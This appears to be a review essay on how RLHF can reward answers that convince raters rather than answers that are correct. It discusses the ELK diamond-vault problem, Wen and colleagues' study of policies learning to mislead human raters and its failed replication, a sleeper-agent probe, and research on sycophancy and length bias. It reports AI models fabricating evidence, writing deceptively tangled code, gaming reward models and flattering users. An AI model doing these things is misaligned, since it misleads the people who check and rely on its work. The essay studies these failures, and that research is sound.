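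The drawback of a broader model is that it always leaves at least as much ambiguity as the true model. Lang and Forré show this in a two-by-two grid, loosely based on the grasping robot, where a hand should press a button and the rater can't see the scene's full layout. If designers assume that she doesn't care how the scene is rotated or mirrored, her ratings identify the right goal. Without that assumption, her feedback is also compatible with goals she would never have.

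For realistic tasks, Lang and Forré propose taking the features from foundation models, which are large, broadly trained networks. Research on sparse autoencoders, which find interpretable features inside language models, suggests that linear functions can extract many human concepts from a network's internal representations. Lang and Forré present their proposal as preliminary and hope others will test it.

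### Asking the system what happened

Designers could ask the AI system what it did instead of working out what the rater believes. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why it is hard to train a system to answer honestly. In its thought experiment, an AI system protects a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One network, the predictor, receives a camera's video and a plan of action and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge these predictions, and the system searches for the plan whose predicted video people would like best. Some plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of them might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera while the video still looked fine.

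The search maximises how things look to the people who judge the video, just as RLHF maximises J_obs. More cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on them. Better plans might get around any number of sensors, and people would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system that guards it.

However, to predict what a tampered camera will show, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a *reporter*, a second output that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. People would train it on simple cases, where they are confident of the answer, and hope that its answers stay honest in harder ones.

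Two different reporters could do well in this training. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's representation of the world into human terms. For example, if the predictor records what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and reports whether it is inside the vault. A *human simulator* works out what a person watching the video would believe and reports that. Both give the same answers in simple cases. When tampering is undetectable, the translator reports the theft, while the simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

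The translator and the simulator can fit the training data equally well. If the people who supply the answers ever make a mistake, the simulator gets a better score, because it reproduces the mistake and the translator doesn't. In the installer example, a human simulator is a model of the rater's belief B, so a rater who asked it about a silent log would get her own guess back.

When they published the report, Christiano and colleagues expected to make significant progress by the end of 2022, or at least to understand clearly why the problem was hard. The Alignment Research Center, which published the report, also invited outside proposals, acknowledging in its announcement, *Prizes for ELK proposals*, that "We don't know how to do direct translation".

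Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes one strategy among the honourable mentions. It takes pairs of situations that look identical on camera, with the diamond safe in one and stolen in the other. A pure human simulator must give the same answers in both, so the strategy rewards reporters whose answers depend on what is really happening. But a reporter could also earn the reward by letting an irrelevant detail of its answer vary with the hidden facts, while still reporting that the diamond is safe.

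In 2024, Lang and colleagues still described the problem as unsolved. EleutherAI, a research group, likewise says on its undated project page *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that there is no surefire way to find out what trained models believe.

Lang and Forré's proposal would avoid one part of the difficulty. A translation from the network's features to the rater's must exist, but nobody has to find it, because the procedure fits her likes and dislikes directly to the network's features. The network must still represent what really happened separately from what the rater believes happened. If the network fails to detect the vulnerabilities she misses, her approval of unsafe code will again count as approval of what the agent actually wrote.

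## Wrong answers that convince: a 2024 experiment and its failed replication

The rater in the installation-log example is theoretical, but *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested a similar worry on real people. Paid raters judged the work of language models before and after RLHF, and the study found that training made wrong answers more convincing without making right answers noticeably more common. ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, published the paper in 2025. A year later, in the conference's blog-post track, three researchers who had read the code concluded that faults in the training set-up could explain much of the effect.

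### Misleading by accident or by design

Wen and colleagues call the effect *U-Sophistry*. The U stands for "unintended", because the designers of the training did not want it to produce persuasive wrong answers. *I-Sophistry* is misleading behaviour that researchers induce on purpose to study it, through the prompt, the training examples or the reward. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), for instance, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write subtly vulnerable code whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt.

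Planted behaviour is convenient to study, but it may differ from behaviour that arises by itself, and a sceptic can object that the models misled people only because someone taught them to. The 2024 paper was meant to answer that objection. Its claim to novelty depends on whether the training followed what Wen and colleagues call "standard, innocuous practices".

Wen and colleagues also distinguish U-Sophistry from reward hacking that anyone can see. In a well-known case from 2016, a boat in a racing game went in circles hitting the same targets for points. Nobody intended this, but anyone watching could see that the boat was not racing well. Misleading a rater is harder for a policy to learn, because training gives it only the reward model's score, so a trick that raises the score must also happen to work on people. They expected such tricks to emerge because a reward model learns from human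 judgements and so picks up some human weaknesses.

### Reading questions, programs and three rewards

The reading questions came from QuALITY, a dataset of long passages averaging about 5,000 tokens each (a token is a short word or part of a longer one). Three to five people, working without a time limit, had settled the correct answer to each question. Wen and colleagues kept two options per question, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. The policy had to choose an option and write an argument for it. For programming, they used APPS, a collection of algorithmic problems with an average of 34 tests each, and counted a program as correct only if it passed all of them.

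Both starting policies were small open models. One was Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned on 531 example answers with arguments, and the other was Deepseek-Coder-7B, fine-tuned on 2,148 reference programs. Further training then optimized each policy to score well on a stand-in for human approval.

Wen and colleagues used two reward models for the reading questions and trained a separate policy on each. The *task-specific* reward model learned from people's verdicts on answers and arguments about QuALITY passages. The *general* one learned from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where users send a prompt to two chatbots and pick the better answer.

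No comparable set of human verdicts existed for APPS, so the programming reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests for its problem and 0 otherwise. The idea came from a pilot study in which raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. This rule correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, almost as closely as two raters' verdicts on the same program correlated with each other (0.63). Raters' verdicts correlated with true correctness at only 0.49.

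The main results use real raters. For reading, Wen and colleagues hired 45 people through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and kept 35 after a trial round that excluded those who blindly agreed with the arguments. They were mostly teachers, writers, editors or students. They had three minutes per question and could see the passage. For programming, 10 of 20 recruits stayed on, mainly students of computer science or electronic engineering. They had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests.

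Raters gave their confidence that an output was correct as 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, and anything above 50% counted as approval. They earned more money for correct verdicts. They didn't know which policy had written an output, and none of them judged the same question twice. The study took 150 hours and used 250 questions from each dataset. In 200 of each 250, the policies before and after training were both right or both wrong, and in the other 50 only one of them was right. Wen and colleagues reweighted the verdicts to estimate the results for ordinary questions.

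### More approval, hardly more correct answers

Correctness barely rose in any of the three settings, but approval rose in all of them. The last column of the table gives the *false positive rate*, the share of wrong outputs that raters accept as right. It covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the before and after figures refer to the same questions.

| Training reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate | False positive rate |
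|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

With the task-specific reward, raters ended up doing worse than if they had tossed a coin. They don't seem to have simply become more trusting, either. If about half the answers were right, a rise of 24 points in the acceptance of wrong answers would have raised overall approval by about 12 points. It rose by only 6, which suggests that raters also turned down more of the right answers. (This is rough arithmetic, because the false positive rate covers only some of the wrong answers.)

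Most raters made more errors on the trained policy's work, so a few gullible raters can't explain the result. Wen and colleagues compared each person's error rate on the two policies and found that it was higher for the trained one among 71% of raters with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general reward and 90% in programming. If training made no difference, differences this large would occur by chance about 3 times in 1,000 in each reading setting, but about 5 times in 100 in programming, where there were only ten raters. The raters also put no less effort into judging the trained policy's work. Readers used their full three minutes for both policies, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained policy's work (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

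Wen and colleagues also ran a control that rewarded the policies for actually being correct. On 160 of the questions, the trained policies were right more often, and the false positive rate rose much less than before. The reading policy's arguments were generally unconvincing, since it hadn't been rewarded for arguing well, and many raters chose "unsure". Wen and colleagues conclude that the imperfect rewards had taught the other policies to exploit human weaknesses. But the control only shows that some imperfection in those rewards mattered, not that the imperfection came from people. That distinction became important when other researchers looked at what the reward models had received.

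### What the convincing errors looked like

The starting policy already made up evidence for its answers, but this evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. The trained policy made up better evidence. On a question about the effects of redirecting funds to open-access journals, it picked the wrong option and backed it with quotations full of economic statistics, which Wen and colleagues describe as fabricated. The rater wrote, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct."

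In other cases the quotations came from the passage but were one-sided. One question was whether the Belphins, the rulers in one story, are robots or aliens. The trained policy wrongly chose aliens and quoted lines that seemed to support this. A rater who looked up the quotations would have found at least some of them in the story.

The trained policy's arguments were also more consistent. The starting policy sometimes began by defending option A and ended up defending option B, which exposed the error. The trained policy usually kept to one option, and where its reasoning confused cause and effect, the mistake was harder to see. A good argument for a right answer should also be consistent and well supported, but raters use these qualities as signs of truth, and training had produced them whether or not the answer was right.

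In programming, the trained policy's wrong programs could pass all three to five tests that a rater wrote, whereas the starting policy's typically failed the first. The trained policy's programs were also harder to read, with more complicated branching and fewer helper functions, the small named pieces that show a reader how a program works. In one example, the starting policy's program passed 58.3% of the official tests, and its structure was clear enough that the rater could find the error just by reading. The trained policy's program passed only 26.8%, but its loops and conditions were so tangled that the rater gave up on reading it and wrote tests instead, all of which it passed.

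The trained policy also made fewer of the errors that raters look for first. In one problem, the program had to determine whether a cinema clerk could give change to everyone in a queue. The starting policy's program looked up the previous two customers even at the front of the queue, where there are none, and the rater quickly noticed. The trained policy's program was also wrong, but it didn't contain this error.

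Wen and colleagues suggest that the policy may have learned to predict the tests people write. A simpler explanation is that training rewarded programs that got easy cases right, and such programs will pass most easy tests, whoever writes them. The policy could learn this without representing the rater, just as the simulated hand did not need to represent a camera.

### A detector that worked only on planted flaws

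A *probe* is a small classifier that uses a network's internal activity instead of its output. MacDiarmid and colleagues had built one for the sleeper agents from a single pair of texts, in which an assistant answers "yes" or "no" when asked whether it is a helpful AI. The difference between the network's activity on the two texts gives a direction, and the probe measures how far new activity points in that direction. When comparing a randomly chosen piece of deliberately flawed code with a randomly chosen piece of good code, the probe ranked the flawed one as more suspicious 99.3% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

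Wen and colleagues strengthened the method by adding a small neural network and searching over many settings. Even the best version did little better than guessing on the policy they had trained. They warn that a detector that works on planted flaws may fail on flaws that arise naturally.

That warning is reasonable, but the probe could also have failed without any deception by the policy. A sleeper agent has learned two ways of writing code and switches between them when it meets the trigger, so the probe has a switch to detect. A policy that writes a wrong program because it can't solve the problem may have no internal sign of the error. The probe would then have nothing to detect, and we could infer little about deception from its failure.

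### Stories cut to a tenth of their length

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) began as an attempt to build on the experiment by repeating it with feedback from an AI system instead of people. The researchers first re-ran the reading task with the general reward model and got the published pattern, in which the reward rose during training while accuracy fell slightly.

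But each of their trained policies gave the same letter, either A or B, in about 98% of its answers. Wen and colleagues hadn't known that the starting policy they released already chose B 88.5% of the time. Chandna and colleagues went through the code to find out why.

Chandna and colleagues found that the training program cut off each story after 482 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length. Llama 2 can take in at most 4,096 tokens, so some cutting was unavoidable, but the program's limit was 8.5 times lower than the model's. To test the effect, they gave GPT-4o the full story, the shortened story, the question and both options, and asked whether the shortened story was still enough to determine the answer. In 86 to 88% of cases, GPT-4o answered that it was not.

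A policy that made perfect use of the remaining 12 to 14% and guessed the rest would be right only about 56 or 57% of the time. In the original run, accuracy went from about 52% to about 50%. So the finding that RLHF didn't improve correctness says very little about RLHF, because there was hardly any room for improvement. (A policy could still have picked up clues from the wording of the options, but that isn't reading comprehension.)

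The reward models had even less information. During training they received the question, the two options and the policy's argument, but no part of the story. Even a perfect judge with only this information couldn't tell a real quotation from an invented one, and could only go by how the argument sounded. The setup differs from Lang and colleagues' model, where the rater sees too little but the agent sees everything, in that the policy was also missing most of the story.

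Chandna and colleagues are slightly too harsh when they write that the 2024 paper never mentions these limits. An appendix table lists the reward model's inputs, and the story isn't among them. But the table also omits the story from the policy's inputs, even though the policy received part of it, so most readers would take the omission for shorthand.

### What happened after the repair

Chandna and colleagues then fixed the reading task and trained again, still with a general reward model. They gave both the policy and the reward model the full story. This required switching to Llama-3.1-8B, a newer model that accepts much longer texts. They also told the policy to reason before answering rather than afterwards, and gave the reward model new instructions, including a warning not to trust quotations that a checker couldn't find in the story.

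| Version of the reading task | Story given to the policy | Story given to the reward model | Accuracy during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | first 482 tokens | none | about 52% → about 50% |
| Repaired | full | full | 49% → 72% |
| New model and instructions, old cuts | drastically shortened | none | stayed close to guessing |

An appendix to the re-examination describes the middle run as going from 36% to 70%, but the gain is large either way. When the policy could find the right answer and the reward model could check it, RLHF made the policy more accurate, as intended.

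Chandna and colleagues added the bottom row to separate the effect of the missing text from that of their other changes. With the stories cut again, the policy learned very little, but its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so by their definition there was no reward hacking. The pattern in the original run therefore also depended on either the older model or the older instructions. This makes the original result look fragile, but it also contradicts the statement in their summary that the reward hacking was "entirely due" to the missing text.

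Their definition is also narrower than the original claim, which didn't require correctness to fall. Wen and colleagues had reported that approval rose while correctness hardly improved. If the reward rose in the last run while accuracy stayed near 50%, that would still be feedback gaming in the wider sense.

### What nobody measured

The re-examination included no human raters, so its conclusion about people depends on the inference that a policy that doesn't exploit the reward model is unlikely to have learned to exploit people. That inference is plausible and follows the original paper's reasoning, but a more accurate policy could still make more convincing errors. The repaired policy was still wrong 28% of the time, and nobody knows whether raters would have found those answers easier or harder to reject than the starting policy's errors.

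The repair would probably have helped even if the false positive rate had risen as much as it did in the original experiment with the general reward, from 46.7% to 70.2%. Before training, 51% of answers were wrong and raters would have accepted 46.7% of those, or about 24 answers in every 100. After training, 28% were wrong and raters would have accepted 70.2% of those, or about 20 answers in every 100. The user would see slightly fewer convincing errors overall, but would be less likely to spot any given error.

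Chandna and colleagues re-ran only one of the three settings. Each run took eight expensive processors about three days, and they could do only one at a time. They didn't retrain the policy with the task-specific reward model, although they point out that this model wasn't given the story either.

The replicators examined the programming task only in part. The code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, which may have removed information the policy needed. It also limited programs to 384 tokens, which could have encouraged the dense code that raters struggled to read. But the replicators didn't retrain the policy without these limits, and they say they would be somewhat surprised if the limits explained most of the effect.

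The control that rewarded true correctness supports that view. Raters of its programs became more confident, and their confidence matched the facts better. If Wen and colleagues used the same limits there, the limits alone probably do not explain why the other programs misled raters. The programming result has therefore held up better than the reading results, although it has the fewest raters and the weakest statistics.

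### The original authors' reply

Wen and colleagues replied that truncation is common. They argue that popular software for this kind of training cuts long texts, and that many companies can't afford to train on full ones, though the richest laboratories may be able to. The reply appears in the version of the re-examination that Chandna and colleagues posted on the internet forum LessWrong on 1 December 2025.

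This may well be true, but it defends a different claim from the paper's. If a company trains a reading model on questions whose answers it has cut out of the text, the model will probably learn to bluff, and it is useful to know that the bluffing convinces people. The paper presented its training as standard RLHF, which most readers would take to mean that the policy can at least attempt the task. A developer who noticed that 86% of the questions had become unanswerable would fix the problem before training.

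Their argument about the reward model is stronger. A person with little time can't check every answer against a long article, so they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate that kind of supervision. Earlier research on how weak judges can supervise stronger models had also withheld the story from the judge. Results from their own raters partly support the argument. Even before RLHF, raters who had the passage in front of them and three minutes to judge got over 40% of their verdicts wrong.

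But a hurried reader still has the text and can look up one quotation in three minutes. If invented quotations are caught even occasionally, training discourages them to some degree. The judges in the earlier research also had help that the reward model lacked, such as a tool that verified quotations and, in some versions, a second model arguing the other side. The reply also doesn't fit the data very well, because the 2024 paper says that the verdicts behind the task-specific reward model came from people without time constraints.

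Most importantly, a rater's lack of time can explain why the reward model wasn't given the story, but not why the policy was given so little of it. Wen and colleagues want to imitate a situation in which an AI system knows more than the person checking its work and could use that knowledge to answer correctly, but their policy mostly couldn't do that.

They also dispute that the flaws put their work on the "intended" side. They never prompted the policy to deceive, never trained it on deceptive examples and never directly rewarded it for deceiving people. But they also write that "intentionality is a spectrum", and they now describe the flaws in the reward models as part of the design and the experiment as a *model organism*, a system that researchers build with a fault to study it.

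They have a point. The distinction between intended and unintended sophistry conflates whether anybody tried to make the policy mislead people with whether the training resembles what developers really do. The evidence favours Wen and colleagues' position that nobody tried to make the policy mislead people. But the paper presented its case as natural, in contrast to artificial ones, so the training also had to be realistic, and for the reading task it was not.

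### What the paper can still support

*Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) separates evidence about what a model does, what effects its behaviour has, and why the behaviour arises. (Fluri, one of the re-examiners, also co-supervised this paper.) A claim that a model misleads people is about effects and typically needs tests on people, but many studies use an AI judge instead. A claim about why the model misleads people needs experiments that rule out other explanations.

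The 2024 paper measures effects unusually well but is weak on their causes. The re-examination does not dispute its measurements of real raters. Raters who could read the story accepted far more wrong answers from a policy that had been rewarded in training for arguments that merely sounded right. This shows that persuasiveness learned from a judge without the text can carry over to people who have it. The paper's descriptions of the policy's tactics also remain useful.

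The paper can't support the claim in its title if "RLHF" means the method as competent developers use it. Its percentages also shouldn't serve as estimates of how much ordinary training misleads people. Chandna and colleagues think the underlying risk is real but expect these figures to be considerably inflated.

Many researchers still cite the paper without this qualification. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) cite it in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* as showing that RLHF can encourage convincing but factually flawed outputs, and don't mention the re-examination in that discussion. But their own results provide some of the evidence that the reading task couldn't.

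The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The paper is mainly about a remedy in which a second player criticises the answer. In the comparison runs without a critic, the judge read the problem and the solution and decided whether the final answer was right. As training went on, the reward rose, but accuracy peaked at about 73% and then declined, and the judge's verdicts became less and less related to whether the answers were correct.

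The policy in this experiment had everything it needed to solve the problems, and its accuracy reached about 77% when Kenton and colleagues rewarded correct answers directly. The judge also had the whole problem, and it got about two thirds right when asked to solve such problems itself. So a policy can learn to exploit a judge even when both have the whole task, provided the judge is weak enough. This answers the main objection to the reading experiment, but only for AI judges.

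The question is still open for people, because nobody appears to have repeated the human study with a repaired version of the training. Such a study would need a policy like the one that reached 72% and a few dozen raters with three minutes per question, and it would count how many of the remaining wrong answers they accept.

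## What raters reward besides correctness

Raters can pick the worse of two answers even when they have everything they need to judge them. They may prefer an answer because it agrees with the user, is longer, or sounds confident. Several large collections of preference data, which record the answers people picked, are public, so researchers can look for these tastes without training a policy.

### Agreement with the user

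In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) first tested five chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all trained partly on human feedback. When a user answered a correct reply with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, Llama 2's accuracy fell by up to 27%. When a user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, the chatbots often accepted the error, although they could name the real author when asked.

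Newer models have long since replaced these five, but the study's way of tracing their behaviour to raters is still useful. Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of choices between chatbot replies. GPT-4 compared the two replies in each pair on 23 features, such as how truthful, empathetic or assertive they were and how well they matched the user's beliefs. Each comparison gave a number φ, which was 1, 0 or −1 depending on which reply had more of the feature. The researchers then fitted this formula to the raters' choices:

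P(first reply preferred) = sigmoid(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each weight α shows how much a feature matters when the other features are equal. The formula predicted the rater's choice in 71.3% of the comparisons held back for testing. A 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data reached about 72%, so the 23 features captured nearly everything the larger model had learned to predict.

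No single feature changed a reply's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the strongest predictors of a win, though not always the strongest. Truthfulness also helped. But the analysis doesn't show whether the users were right, and a good reply to someone who is right will usually agree with them.

Sharma and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment using only false beliefs. They collected 266 misconceptions and sorted them into eight levels of difficulty, based on the probability Claude 2 assigned to each being true. Claude 2's reward model then scored flattering answers, which endorsed the misconception, and truthful ones, which corrected it. The flattering answer scored higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. But this comparison favored the flattering answer, because it was the most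 persuasive of 4,096 attempts and the correction gave no reasons. Corrections that explained the error usually scored higher than the flattering answer, although on the hardest misconceptions they still scored lower 45% of the time.

Crowdworkers also compared flattering answers with corrections that included explanations. Five people judged each pair, without internet access. They tended to prefer the corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These raters weren't the users who held the false beliefs, so they had no personal reason to enjoy the agreement. On hard questions, some of them probably chose the flattering answer because they didn't know it was wrong, not because they liked flattery. Better-informed raters could avoid that mistake.

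### Length and confidence

Length is easier to study than flattery because a program can count words. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained policies on three sets of comparisons. In WebGPT, people chose between long answers to general questions. In Stack, the preferred answer was the one with more upvotes on a technical forum. In RLCD, a program made the pairs by prompting a model for better and worse replies, and no person chose between them.

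| Dataset | Longer answer preferred | Correlation between score and length | Average length before and after training | Share of reward gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 0.72 | 100 → 230 tokens | 2% |
| Stack | 59.6% | 0.55 | 203 → 257 tokens | 53% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 0.67 | 59 → 94 tokens | 27% |

To calculate the last column, Singhal and colleagues compared answers of similar length from before and after training. On WebGPT, answers of similar length scored hardly any better after training, so the policy had raised its reward almost entirely by writing longer answers.

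The raters only slightly preferred longer answers, but the reward model exaggerated this preference. Singhal and colleagues tracked how the model's predictions for each comparison changed during training and found that it learned little from most comparisons. It became confident mainly about a small number of easy pairs, in which the raters had usually preferred the longer answer. When it was confidently wrong, it had usually scored the longer answer higher.

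They also replaced the reward model with a formula that looked only at length:

1 − |length/L − 1|

This formula gives the highest reward when an answer is exactly L tokens long. On WebGPT, policies trained on it beat the starting policy in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for ordinary RLHF. On RLCD, the figures were 64% and 63%. AI models judged these comparisons and may be biased toward long answers, but that can't fully explain the results. When Singhal and colleagues took the longest of eight answers from the starting policy, the answers were even longer but won only about half the time. They suggest that the penalty for drifting from the starting policy stopped the trained policy from padding its answers with repetition, so it had to add detail instead. Some of the extra length may therefore have been useful.

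A confident tone also makes raters miss errors. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave language models hidden instructions to sound authoritative or cautious. Separate groups of crowdworkers scored the answers for quality, marked factual and other errors, and rated how assertive the answers were. The researchers checked 300 examples of each type of error themselves. Crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for assertive answers. Crowdworkers reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer.

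Quality scores correlated with assertiveness at 0.68. This doesn't prove that raters reward assertiveness itself, since better answers may also deserve more confidence. But in a separate test, factual errors lowered quality scores much less than refusals to answer did. Raters are also less likely to notice an error in an assertive answer, and they penalise it only lightly if they do.

Hosking and colleagues offer preliminary evidence that RLHF makes models more assertive. Meta's Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command model at the same level of quality. This comparison is weak evidence, because the two models differ in size, training data and much else, and two of the three researchers worked at Cohere.

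### From a slight preference to a habit

A 6-point effect sounds too small to worry about. Shapira and colleagues explain how training can turn it into a strong habit.

They consider prompts in which the user holds a false belief, and divide the possible answers into those that agree with it and those that correct it. They assume that the reward model has unlimited data and fits it perfectly, and that training reaches the exact optimum. If choices follow the Bradley–Terry rule, the difference between two answers' scores is the logarithm of the odds that raters pick one over the other:

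r(agreeing) − r(correcting) = ln(P/(1 − P))

Suppose raters choose between an answer that agrees with the user and one that corrects the user, and let P be the probability that they pick the agreeing answer. Shapira and colleagues prove that agreeing answers get higher scores on average exactly when log(P/(1 − P)), averaged over all such pairs, is positive. When this average is positive, weak optimisation makes the policy more sycophantic.

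Suppose that raters pick the flattering answer 60% of the time in every such pair. The odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, so the reward gap is ln 1.5, about 0.41. At the optimum, training multiplies the odds of a flattering answer by exp(gap/λ), where λ is the weight of the drift penalty. With λ at 0.1, the odds grow about 58-fold. A policy that flattered half the time before training now does so about 98% of the time. Smaller preferences also grow:

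| Raters pick the flattering answer | Reward gap | Growth in odds at λ = 0.1 | Flattering answers after training, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52.5% | 0.10 | 2.7-fold | 73% |
| 56% | 0.24 | 11-fold | 92% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 58-fold | 98% |

In the last row, raters preferred the honest answer 40% of the time, but the trained policy gives it only 2% of the time. Training rewards the policy a little each time it flatters, not for matching the proportions in the data, and at this λ the penalty is too weak to prevent the shift toward flattery.

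These figures are illustrations rather than forecasts, because real training stops short of the optimum and reward models differ in scale. The λ of 0.1 isn't extreme, since Singhal and colleagues used values of 0.04 and 0.12. Flattering answers also differ from honest ones in ways besides agreement. If raters value truthfulness as much as agreement, the two effects can cancel out when an answer can't both be truthful and agree with the rater.

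How often raters prefer flattery also isn't enough to predict whether optimisation will make a policy more sycophantic. Suppose they pick the flattering answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the flattery is grotesque. They still choose flattery 54% of the time overall. But the average log-odds of choosing it are about −0.09, so weak optimisation would make the policy less sycophantic.

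Shapira and colleagues add that a policy confident in its own knowledge is effectively protected, because it rarely produces the flattering answers that training could reinforce. That holds for weak optimisation, but in the 58-fold example, a policy that flattered only 1% of the time would end up flattering about 37% of the time.

One study tested how often real reward models favour agreement by generating 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of many prompts containing a mistaken belief, then scoring them with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. Optimising for the reward by picking the highest-scoring of several answers made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest.

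The proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty from the score of every answer that agrees with a false belief:

penalty = max(0, λ · ln(m₁/m₀))

Here m₁ is the average of exp(r/λ) over the starting policy's agreeing answers, and m₀ is the same average over its correcting answers. In the 60% example, m₁/m₀ is about 58 and the penalty is 0.41, which exactly cancels the reward gap. Shapira and colleagues prove that this penalty gives the policy closest to ordinary RLHF's result among all policies no more sycophantic than the starting policy.

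The penalty only stops training from increasing flattery, so a policy that already flattered half the time would go on doing so. It also requires a detector that recognises agreement and some way to know that the user is wrong. Agreement is often implicit, and a policy could learn to flatter in ways the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues didn't train a model with the penalty, though they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy.

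They also conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt judges the answers, because that person is likely to share the prompt's mistakes. User feedback, which OpenAI used in the ChatGPT update it withdrew in April 2025, usually comes from the person who wrote the prompt.

### Whether raters prefer agreement when it is wrong

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) re-examined preference data and, unlike the 2023 analysis, distinguished agreement with valid claims from agreement with invalid ones. An AI grader judged whether the user's claim was valid and how strongly each answer agreed with it. The data came from HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena votes and Community Alignment, a collection of choices by people in five countries.

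| Dataset | Preferred answer agrees more | Both agree equally | Preferred answer agrees less |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call this preference weak and note that it was often largest where the user was right. For valid factual claims, the more agreeable answer's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 14 to 15 percentage points in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, the margin was 3 points in HH-RLHF and 23 in Chatbot Arena, while in Community Alignment the more agreeable answer lost slightly more often than it won. They conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that models learn to flatter because raters like agreement.

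This correction is fair about the raters, but we can conclude less from it about the models that learn from them. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, close to the 60% in the worked example. Much of that agreement was deserved, but a reward model that can't tell valid claims from invalid ones may learn only that agreement scores well. Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but didn't train any models on these choices to test it.

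Chatbot Arena also turns its votes into a public ranking, so companies have a reason to appeal to voters' tastes. In August 2024, the site's operators began correcting for style by adding an answer's length and its use of headings, lists and bold type to the formula that predicts votes, so that these features would affect the ranking less. Such a correction covers only the features that its designers choose to measure, and warmth and flattery are harder to measure than headings. In April 2025, Meta announced its Llama 4 models and advertised a score that put one of them, Maverick, in second place. But the version on the site was tuned for conversation and wasn't the model that the public could download. Meta had labelled it as experimental, but the operators said that the company should have been clearer. The downloadable version later ranked far lower.

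### Choices that people don't recognise

These studies assume that a rater's recorded choice reflects a real preference. A psychology experiment from 2005 gives reason to doubt this. People chose the more attractive of two faces and then explained their choice while looking at a photograph. When the experimenters had secretly given them the photograph of the other face, people noticed at the time in only 13% of cases.

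Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether people would point out that a chatbot reply they had chosen had been swapped for one they had rejected. Fifty participants, recruited online, each compared 20 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF. After some of the choices, a new page showed one reply, labeled as the participant's selection, and asked why it was better. Four times per person, the page showed the rejected reply instead. Participants pointed out only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 reported none.

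In one case, the question was why people call Lucifer the morning star. The participant chose a reply that explained the link with the planet Venus. The page then showed the other reply, which said that Lucifer *is* a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

The explanations suggest that people were less blind than the 91% implies. Wu had AI raters trace the content of each one.

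| Explanation | Swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the swap | 18 | 9.0% |
| Fits the reply the participant had chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Fits the reply on the page | 42 | 21.0% |
| Too vague to tell | 71 | 35.5% |

In about a third of cases, people defended their real choice without mentioning that the page showed a different reply. Only a fifth clearly gave reasons for the reply they had rejected. Many of the vague explanations, such as "Good response. I like it", may have come from people hurrying through a paid task. The page also showed one reply on its own, which made the swap harder to spot.

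The 91% figure isn't an error rate for preference data, because nobody swaps raters' choices in ordinary rating work. But the experiment does cast doubt on the common safeguard of asking raters to explain their choices, since their explanations won't reliably reveal whether they stand by them. It also suggests that many of the choices were weakly held. Wu's participants agreed with the original HH-RLHF raters only 56.1% of the time.

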